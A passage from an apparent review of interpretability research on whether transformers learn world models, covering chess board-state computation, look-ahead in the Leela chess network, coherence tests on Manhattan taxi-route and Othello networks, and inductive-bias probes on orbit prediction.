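None of these studies traces how a network computes the board state from the moves. Judging by them, nobody has found a chess counterpart to Othello-GPT's A4 rule or to its flip circuits. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features for what is on each square of a chess board, but not the steps that produce those features. Research on look-ahead in the chess network Leela doesn't show these steps either, because Leela receives the position as input.

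When Toshniwal and colleagues limited a transformer's attention to the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves, its rate of legal moves fell from 92.9% to 86.0% (with 50,000 training games). A chess position sums up nearly everything that matters about the earlier moves, so a network that carried the board forward would have little need to look back at them. The drop therefore suggests that the ordinary transformer recomputes much of the board from old moves.

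Karvonen's smaller network represents the board accurately by layer 6, but the larger one doesn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. The larger network seems to spread the computation over the layers it has, since one might expect both networks to finish at about the same layer if they ran the same procedure with a fixed number of steps. That would fit the gradual correction seen in Othello-GPT, but it is little evidence of whether the steps follow a common rule.

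For games in UCI notation, at least, there is a compact procedure for identifying the piece on a given square, such as b5. It finds the last move that ended on b5, then the last earlier move that ended on that move's starting square, and so on back to the piece's original position. A piece that has moved ten times requires ten such steps, which is a lot for a 12-layer network that also has to choose a move, although the network could save layers by combining steps. Guessing the piece from the shape of its latest move takes only one step, but it can't distinguish a rook from a queen that has moved along a rank or file. Researchers could look for the first method by checking whether errors increase with the number of times a piece has moved, and for the second by checking whether errors are concentrated on pieces whose latest move was ambiguous.

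## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

The chess language models have to infer the position from a list of moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) gives its network the position as input, so finding the current board inside the network would not show that the network had inferred it. A more informative test is whether the network also represents what could happen next. Strong human players and conventional chess programs work through possible continuations before they move. Leela's network might do something similar, or it might evaluate each position by its resemblance to positions from training.

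The full Leela engine combines the network with a search program that explores many continuations and runs the network on the resulting positions. The studies below mostly use the network alone and run it once per position, so any look-ahead must happen in a single pass through its layers.

### The network and the puzzles

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela that is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, each with 24 attention heads. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and every square can attend to every other. Its policy output gives a probability for each legal move, and its value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy's score for a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it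 lands on.

The network learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela used search, so training rewarded it for predicting the results of a search it could not run. A bot using a slightly smaller version of the network without search reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

Many positions don't require look-ahead, because a good move is obvious. To find positions that might, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They kept a puzzle only if Leela assigned at least 50% probability to each of the player's correct moves, while a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters assigned none of them more than 10%. The weaker network also had to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that there was one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

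This filter favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply captures the piece the player has just moved in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the paper's main example, White wins in three moves (counting each player's turn as one move):

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8.
2. Black has only one legal reply, which is to capture the knight with the pawn from h7. This opens the h-file.
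3. White slides a rook from d4 to h4. The rook attacks the king along the open file, and it is checkmate.

The first move looks bad by simple measures, since it gives away a knight. It is good only because of the third move.

### Activations on the square of a future move

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, it has to store something about the third move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store this in the activations for the squares involved in that move, and tested this with activation patching. They changed the position slightly to spoil the winning line, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations from one square in one layer into a run on the original. If the winning move then becomes less likely, those activations carried information the network needed.

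The change has to be subtle, or simple heuristics would respond to it too. The researchers therefore chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but barely affected the weak network. In the example, they changed h6, which has to be empty for the mate to work, so the change must have put something there, between the rook on h4 and the king.

In the early layers, patching h6, the changed square, had the largest effect. Patching h4, where the rook will land, became important in the middle layers, and patching g6, where the first move lands, had the largest effect in the late layers. The same sequence appeared on average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. With that square, the first move's landing square and the changed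 square excluded, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

### Heads that connect the moves

The information on h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the score for the knight move. When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) stood out. It often copies information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first.

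A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set only the weight for this pair to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the whole network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

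They also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece that makes that move from carrying information away from the square where it lands. They kept the link to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

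These results depend heavily on sacrifices. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. For L12H12 the result reversed, and the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

### A probe for the third move

The last line of evidence is a probe that predicts where the third move will land. Let t be the landing square of the first move and h_y the activations on square y. The probe gives each square the score

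score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t) + c,

where U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the prediction. The formula copies the way an attention head compares two squares, because L12H12 suggested that the network links these squares in this way.

After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. The probe therefore doesn't solve the puzzles by itself, but an untrained network is an easy baseline to beat. Testing a probe on the weak network, or on simple facts such as which squares a piece can reach with check, would show how much of the 92% requires anything like look-ahead.

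The probe is also weaker evidence than the patching that the network uses look-ahead information. In the podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner told host Daniel Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often damaged the network's play, but similar random changes did too. His team had no result in which adding a probe direction made the network choose a different line.

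### Look-ahead, search and tactical patterns

In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. He uses "look-ahead" to mean representing future moves along one line and using them to choose the current move. Search also requires comparing several lines. The 2024 experiments tested only a single line, and the paper doesn't claim that the network searches.

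A commenter on the post argued that even the term "look-ahead" may be too strong. The network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This is a pattern in the current position, though the tactic it describes takes several moves. A general look-ahead algorithm would work out the positions that likely moves lead to and evaluate them.

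The experiments rule out a pattern that goes straight from the position to the knight move without representing the rook move, but not one built from parts, such as "a rook could give mate on h4 if the h-file opened". The network might well store that part on h4, and L12H12 could then carry it to g6. This would still be look-ahead by Jenner's definition, so he and the commenter disagree more about how general the mechanism is than about what happens in this puzzle.

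Evidence that Leela represents future positions would separate the two accounts better than evidence that it represents future moves. In the example, the position after Black's reply has h7 empty and the pawn on g6. Jenner's team considered probing for future boards but found it hard to decide what to look for, since several may be plausible and the network could store them in many ways. Patching the squares of Black's reply also had no comparable effect. This is a little surprising if the network plays out the line, although they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

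Another test uses the network's value output, which should predict a win if the network picks a move because it has found a forced mate. A critic tried this in 2024 on 1,895 composed problems with a single winning move. The network chose the right first move in just over half of them. Its average win probability was only about 40% for the mates it solved, compared with 30% for those it missed, and was no lower for longer mates. One reply was that these problems are so hard that the network often gets the first move right by luck, which the filter in the original study was meant to prevent. The result is therefore weak evidence about the filtered puzzles, but it suggests that the network can often find a winning move without having worked out the win.

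The paper says that the researchers don't know the exact algorithm, that they studied unusually complex positions, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do. Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect at all. He guessed that some look-ahead always happens but makes little difference when heuristics already give the answer.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

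*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had an effect in most kinds of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, though better than probes on an untrained network.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. For three-move puzzles, different heads mattered for different patterns:

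| Pattern | What happens | Most important heads |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | The player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that replied | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

The attention head L12H12 also works later in the line. If a sacrifice comes on the third move and the follow-up on the fifth, the head carries information back from the fifth move's square. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in some longer lines that don't. Cruz concludes that we can't tell from the results whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

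Cruz looked for search in 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. Both lines therefore affect the choice. But the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so weakening one line would have a similar effect even if the network recognised the two lines as independent patterns.

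Jenner described a more telling test to Filan. In positions with two ways to force mate, interfering with either one alone left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it. This is what we would expect if the network took the better of the two lines, but the team tried the test on only a few puzzles and did not publish it.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final policy step to the activations after each layer to see how its choice of move changes. Playing strength rose quickly to an Elo rating of 993 after layer 5, rose only to 1082 by layer 10, then climbed to 2268 by the end. In one puzzle whose solution begins with a knight sacrifice, the preferred move changed from queen moves to captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the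 end to the sacrifice.

In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The patching and attention results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network evidently represents the winning continuation in many of these puzzles but still plays a different move.

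Some of the early successes could be luck, since middle layers tend to rank aggressive moves highly and 77% of the forgotten solutions are checks. But in 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, just before the final MLP.

The researchers attribute the forgotten solutions to a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the activations after layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This shows that the preference matters, but it doesn't show that the change simply restores lost solutions, because on a general set of 10,000 puzzles it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The reported percentages imply that these were about 45% of the newly solved puzzles. Most forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, so encouraging riskier play should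 help even where the network had not found the answer.

### One reusable step or many tactical motifs

A look-ahead step that takes a position and a move and works out the result would be a compact procedure, because the same step would apply to forks, sacrifices and quiet moves. If Leela instead had a separate circuit for each motif, a description of its look-ahead would grow with the number of motifs, even if every circuit represented future moves correctly.

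Leela's design makes it compact in one way, because it applies the same weights to all 64 squares. A head that connects h4 to g6 can therefore connect other pairs too, whereas Othello-GPT needs separate neurons for A4 and A5. The head L12H12 is more general still, because it works at several points in a line of moves. But if Leela looked ahead using a single general step, that step should not depend so much on whether the opponent captures the piece that just moved, or on whether the line ends in mate. The evidence fits a moderate number of broad mechanisms better than either a single step or a separate circuit for every tactic.

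A study of a newer Leela network points towards the longer description. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's attention and MLP layers with approximations made of many sparse features. Some features are general, such as one for the squares a bishop can reach, while others correspond to tactics, such as a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen. The feature for that tactic was active in only 11.6% of the cases its description covers, so if the network detects the tactic reliably, other features must detect most of them. The method may exaggerate how finely the network splits a tactic across features, as with the autoencoders trained on Othello-GPT.

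Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's top two moves and found an average overlap of 7%. They call this parallel reasoning. Low overlap isn't evidence against a shared procedure, because two moves usually involve different pieces and threats. One of their examples is harder to reconcile with a reliable look-ahead step. White can give checkmate at once, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranks another move higher. Removing a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate raises the probability to 91.7%. A procedure that played the move and checked the resulting position for mate would not depend on that pawn.

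Unfamiliar positions test generality indirectly, but the available results are for chess transformers other than Leela. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a network rated 2750 at standard chess drops towards amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that another network reliably followed the rules in very unusual positions, but adapted its strategy only partly in Chess960 and in Horde, a variant with a large number of pawns. Against human players on Lichess, it played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess. Neither result isolates look-ahead, since a network could look ahead well and still misjudge unfamiliar openings.

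Leela also can't repeat a step with the same weights, because each layer has its own and runs only once. It would need a copy of the step in several layers. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and can reuse the same weights as it extends a plan. But on a 40 × 40 level, the plan faded and the network could not extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. The paper notes that the chess studies have identified particular mechanisms rather than the whole learned algorithm. Without an account of that algorithm, we don't know how short a description of Leela's look-ahead could be.

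## A model trained on New York taxi routes, and tests of coherence

Probes and interventions can show that a network stores a state and uses it, but researchers rarely use them to compare how the network behaves after different histories. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues built tests of coherence that need only a network's outputs. They mainly tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The networks almost always choose a legal next turn, but a map drawn from their routes looks little like Manhattan.

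### Defining a state by what can follow it

The tests apply to any deterministic finite automaton, a system such as Othello or a street map that has a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each move changes the state. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two histories reach the same state in the smallest automaton for a given set of valid sequences exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. If they reach different states, at least one continuation is valid after only one of them.

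A researcher can therefore check whether a network has the right states without knowing how it stores them. This can be difficult because the continuation that separates two states may be long. In Vafa and colleagues' tall version of Connect-4, the shortest continuation that separates one pair of boards has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid on both.

### A map of four intersections

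Suppose a town has four intersections and three two-way streets:

| Intersection | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A | East to B, south to C |
| B | West to A |
| C | North to A, east to D |
| D | West to C |

Every ride starts at A. The routes E (east) and SNE (south, north, east) both end at B, while SE ends at D. The only legal turn at B or D is west, so a network that treated B and D as the same place would still get the next turn right. The mistake would show only when testing two turns in a row. WS is valid from B, because it leads through A to C, but not from D, because west leads to C, which has no street going south.

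The compression test uses two histories that reach the same state, such as E and SNE. If the network accepts WS after E but rejects it after SNE, it fails on that pair. The compression score is the share of pairs for which the test finds no such disagreement.

The distinction test uses histories that reach different states, such as E and SE. It looks at continuations that separate the two states only at their last move. With a limit of three turns, WS is the only one that is valid from B but not from D. Two scores compare the network with the true map:

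- Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that really are valid after the first history and invalid after the second.

If the network accepts WS and WEE after E and neither after SE, its recall is 1. Its precision is only 1/2, because WEE is not legal after either E or SE.

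A good score on either the compression test or the distinction test means little without a good score on the other. For example, a program that picks Connect-4 columns at random treats all move histories alike, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is 0.

Real networks give every token some probability, so the tests need a threshold for "accepts". Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%. For each pair of histories in the compression test, they sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the model rejected even one token.

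### Three kinds of route

The researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014 and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The ride records didn't include the routes, so they generated three training sets:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between its two points.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes, each the shortest after random delays on every street, as if from traffic.
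- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that take a random street at each intersection.

Each sequence lists the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions, and an end marker. The end marker is legal only at the destination, so the state includes the taxi's location and its destination.

On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

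| Training routes | Top next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed to match up half of the identical ones. Its compression score, which measures this matching, was 100% when the test compared only single next turns, so the failures appear only over longer continuations.

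The compression test is very strict. Thirty continuations of 60 turns require 1,800 checks. If disagreements were independent, an average of one per about 2,600 checks would lower the score to 0.50.

### The reconstructed street map

To see what map would fit the random-walk network's routes, Vafa and colleagues generated routes for 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of intersections. They drew the true streets wherever a route followed them. When a route made an illegal turn, they added a false street, choosing the one that allowed the largest number of later turns to fit the map.

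The result has streets labelled northwest that lead east, and streets that would have to pass over others. About 20% of the routes were invalid, far more than in the earlier test, because these pairs didn't follow the training distribution.

A model with an accurate internal map might also produce routes that yield a strange reconstructed map if it made occasional mistakes. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and changed one random turn in 20% of them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the model's routes. So random mistakes at that rate don't explain the result, although other kinds of error might.

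### Forced detours

A driver with a good map can recover from a wrong turn, so Vafa and colleagues tested the networks by sometimes replacing a chosen turn with a random legal one. They always left a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
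| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop for shortest paths is worse than it looks, because a single detour seems to usually make a route invalid. These routes average about 38 turns, so with detours on 1% of turns, about 68% of rides (0.99³⁸) would have no detour, which is almost exactly the share of valid routes. The random-walk network was far more robust, though its share of valid routes fell to 51% when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turns it ranked lowest.

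### Othello and the choice of training games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. They simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that appeared in at least two games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

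The random-game network therefore passes the coherence test as well as the earlier tests of readout and use. This makes it the best case so far for a world model in something close to the strong sense, even if it computes the board with many local rules. The championship network fails the coherence test badly, even though all its games were valid when nobody interfered.

One likely reason is that random games reach many unusual positions, and every legal move has an equal chance of coming next. Championship games leave out most of the bad moves, so a network can predict these games well without learning what happens after a bad move. Shortest paths have the same gap, because they never include a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

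The quantity of data could also matter, since the random-game network had about 180 times as many games to learn from. But in the taxi experiment, the noisy-path network did far worse than the random-walk network, even though it was the same size and processed more training tokens (about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times). So the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

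The tests also favour networks trained on random data. A network that predicts expert play should give a terrible but legal move a probability below 1%, and the distinction test counts such a move as rejected, so even a perfect predictor of championship games would have low recall. This doesn't explain the collapse under detours, because the detour test requires only that the network's top choices be legal. But all these tests use random histories, which differ more from championship games than from the random training data.

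In chess, the evidence on training data is more mixed. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had each play Black against an adversary that chose the legal moves most likely to draw an illegal reply. The adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, compared with about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games.

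The human-game network did worse when games began with random moves. After 30 such moves by each player, the adversary succeeded 86% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the network had seemed reliable because its moves lead games back towards familiar positions. Still, 86% is below 97%, so training on random games doesn't always produce the more robust network.

### A correct map that the network misreads

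A network might hold a correct map and still produce bad routes because it makes mistakes when using it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives strong evidence for this by examining the internals of the taxi network trained on random walks.

The researchers calculated a direction in the residual stream for each intersection by averaging the activations there and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position from one intersection to another, both one turn from the destination. The network chose the right turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used directions for random intersections.

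The network also represents the streets. Linear probes could predict with 89% accuracy which intersection a legal turn would lead to, even at intersections left out of the probes' training. A separate signal represents the direction of the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of turns legal but reduced the share of distant destinations reached from 94% to 23%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to the network misidentifying the current intersection. The directions that represent 4,516 intersections in the residual stream overlap, with 90% of their variation in only 244 of its 1,600 dimensions. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, another intersection's signal can exceed it, and the network may output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these errors still produce legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns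 tend to have similar directions.

The signal is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination. States at least 60 moves into the ride and 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of the states in the researchers' version of the map test but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. In ordinary rides, they made up only 0.1% of states.

This also explains why the corrupted routes were a weak control. Changing one turn leaves the rest of the route intact, so a single short false street can often account for the change. A network that loses track of the current location may continue the route from a completely different place, and the reconstruction then needs a less plausible street to make the route fit.

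The low compression score has a similar cause. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When the researchers changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations at most four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The network usually represents its location correctly when the test begins, but stops tracking it accurately during a long continuation.

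When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. Either the network has problems besides losing track of its location, or an edit at one layer can't fully correct that problem. In both cases, the network is still not coherent, because it treats some equivalent histories differently even though it passes the tests of readout and use.

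No short rule generates Manhattan's streets, so any accurate map has to contain something like a list of them. But a network can still use a compact procedure to follow a ride, by combining the last position with the latest turn. Erasing position information from earlier moves cut accuracy at reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy stayed at 99.0% when information about the earlier turns was erased instead. The network therefore seems to carry its position forward rather than recompute it from the whole route, though this doesn't show how its layers compute each new position.

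### The threshold for a valid continuation

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and the scores depend heavily on it. These are the random-walk network's scores at four thresholds, from a smaller set of tests:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

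As Vafa and colleagues point out, the network never gets all three scores right, but at a threshold of 0.01% it comes much closer than the headline compression score of 0.50 suggests. The networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths do badly at every threshold, and their distinction recall never exceeds 0.34.

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by testing only whether the network's top choice is legal after every valid history, so a single illegal choice is enough to fail. None of their 24 networks passed, although those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. They also argue that the boards their probes recovered had little effect on the networks' predictions. That conclusion is less secure, because they probed the last layer, and Karvonen's edits suggest that a chess network has already used the board before that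 layer.

### Rare failures and longer training

A single wrong turn is usually enough to ruin the shortest-path network's route, which is a practical problem because real drivers take wrong turns. The random-walk network was barely affected by detours on up to half of its turns. Its difficulty with detours on 75% of turns arguably matters less, since nobody needs a route planner to handle that many.

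Longer training may also remove some failures. Vafa and colleagues trained on the random-walk data for only one pass. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same data for six passes and reported a compression score of 0.65. With random detours on 75% of turns, 85% of these networks' routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study.

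They also trained a version that had to predict its own next hidden state (the final layer's output) from the current one and the next token. This rewards the network for summarising the past in its current state instead of relying on earlier tokens. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95%. The hidden states also became more compact, with an effective dimension of about 53 instead of 160.

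But the compression gains are uncertain. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the two smaller networks, they got 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than the original network's 0.52. Studies that trained networks to predict several tokens ahead also conflict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the taxi benchmark, while Teoh and colleagues found no improvement.

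### Seating puzzles for general-purpose models

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. The state in these puzzles is the set of arrangements that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it gave consistent answers about further clues in only 21% of cases. The most consistent of the eight models did so in 53% of cases.

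The models reasoned in writing before answering, so a slip in that reasoning could make their answers inconsistent even if they understood the puzzle. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. More broadly, the method doesn't suit open-ended tasks with no single correct answer, as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) notes, and most uses of language models are of that kind.

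### What high next-token accuracy leaves open

All three taxi networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, but their internal representations differ greatly. Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but only 13% in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy-path network by the same measure. Their street probes were right 89% of the time for the random-walk network, 24% for the shortest-path network and 12% for the noisy-path network. The shortest-path and noisy-path networks both represent the direction of the destination, which probably helps them find routes without a detailed map.

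A better probe narrows the gap in how accurately position can be read from a network, but not in how the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe identified the current intersection in the shortest-path network 91% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited the position represented in that network, the edit worked more than half the time for only 15% of intersections.

High next-token accuracy is therefore not enough to infer a correct world model, because a network can reach the same score with a detailed map or with very little of one. Incoherent behaviour also does not prove that a network has no map, as the random-walk network shows.

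## A model trained on planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predict where a planet will be, but they apply only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers tides and falling apples. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's forces, or neither.

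Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2025. In their earlier coherence tests, they examined networks trained on taxi routes, using the task the networks were trained for. In the new test, they gave a trained network other tasks about the same world and examined how it generalised.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner that has seen only a few examples must guess about the rest. Its inductive bias is its tendency to guess in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned the true state of the world, Vafa and colleagues reason, it should tend to guess that new quantities depend on that state too. Their "inductive bias probe" doesn't read a network's activations, unlike the probes in earlier sections. It works as follows:

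1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the true state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a few labelled histories, which means continuing its training on this small new dataset.
3. Record the network's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with many invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.

Two scores summarise the predictions. R-IB, for "respecting state", is the probability that two histories that reach the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, for "distinguishing state", is the probability that two histories that reach different states get different predictions. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores to make 1 perfect on both.

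The lamp from the first section is off at the start. Button A switches it, and button B does nothing. Suppose each task supplies labels for two histories, A (lamp on) and B (lamp off), and the network has to label four longer ones. The table shows the network's predictions when A is labelled 1 and B is labelled 0, and its scores over all four ways of labelling A and B.

| Basis of the predictions | AB (on) | BA (on) | AA (off) | BB (off) | R-IB | D-IB |
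|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last button pressed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None, always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None, random guesses | varies | varies | varies | varies | 0 | 1 |

A high score on one measure therefore means little by itself. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compare the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns the same tasks.

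The test covers one requirement of a "world model" in the strong sense, that it carry over to new tasks. A network that fails the test can still have a world model in the weak sense, because it may store the state and use it only for the task it was trained on.

### Predicting orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They left out the gravitational pull between planets, so each planet follows an ellipse. Each sequence lists the positions of the bodies every week or every six months. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

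The network predicts orbits in new solar systems with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it is about 1,000 times smaller.

For the inductive bias probe, the researchers invented 100 tasks with 100 examples each. The answers were weighted sums of relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which determine an orbit in Newton's mechanics. Unlike the oracle, the fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

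### Predicting forces

In a more concrete test, the researchers checked whether the network could learn to predict gravitational force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. The oracle, which averaged the forces at the two most similar known states, did well with the same examples.

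They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, by trying out combinations of simple operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. Newton's law would give F ∝ m₁m₂/r². From five samples of the network's predictions, each called a "galaxy", the search returned these formulas:

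| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five don't even contain the distance. For the oracle, the search found Newton's law every time.

The formulas for the five galaxies probably differ because no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search settles on a different bad one each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but the galaxies are random samples from the same test set and the predictions all come from the same kind of fine-tuning, so there is no reason for the law to change between them. The differing formulas are still evidence against a compact law of gravity, but they don't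 show that the network switches between several laws.

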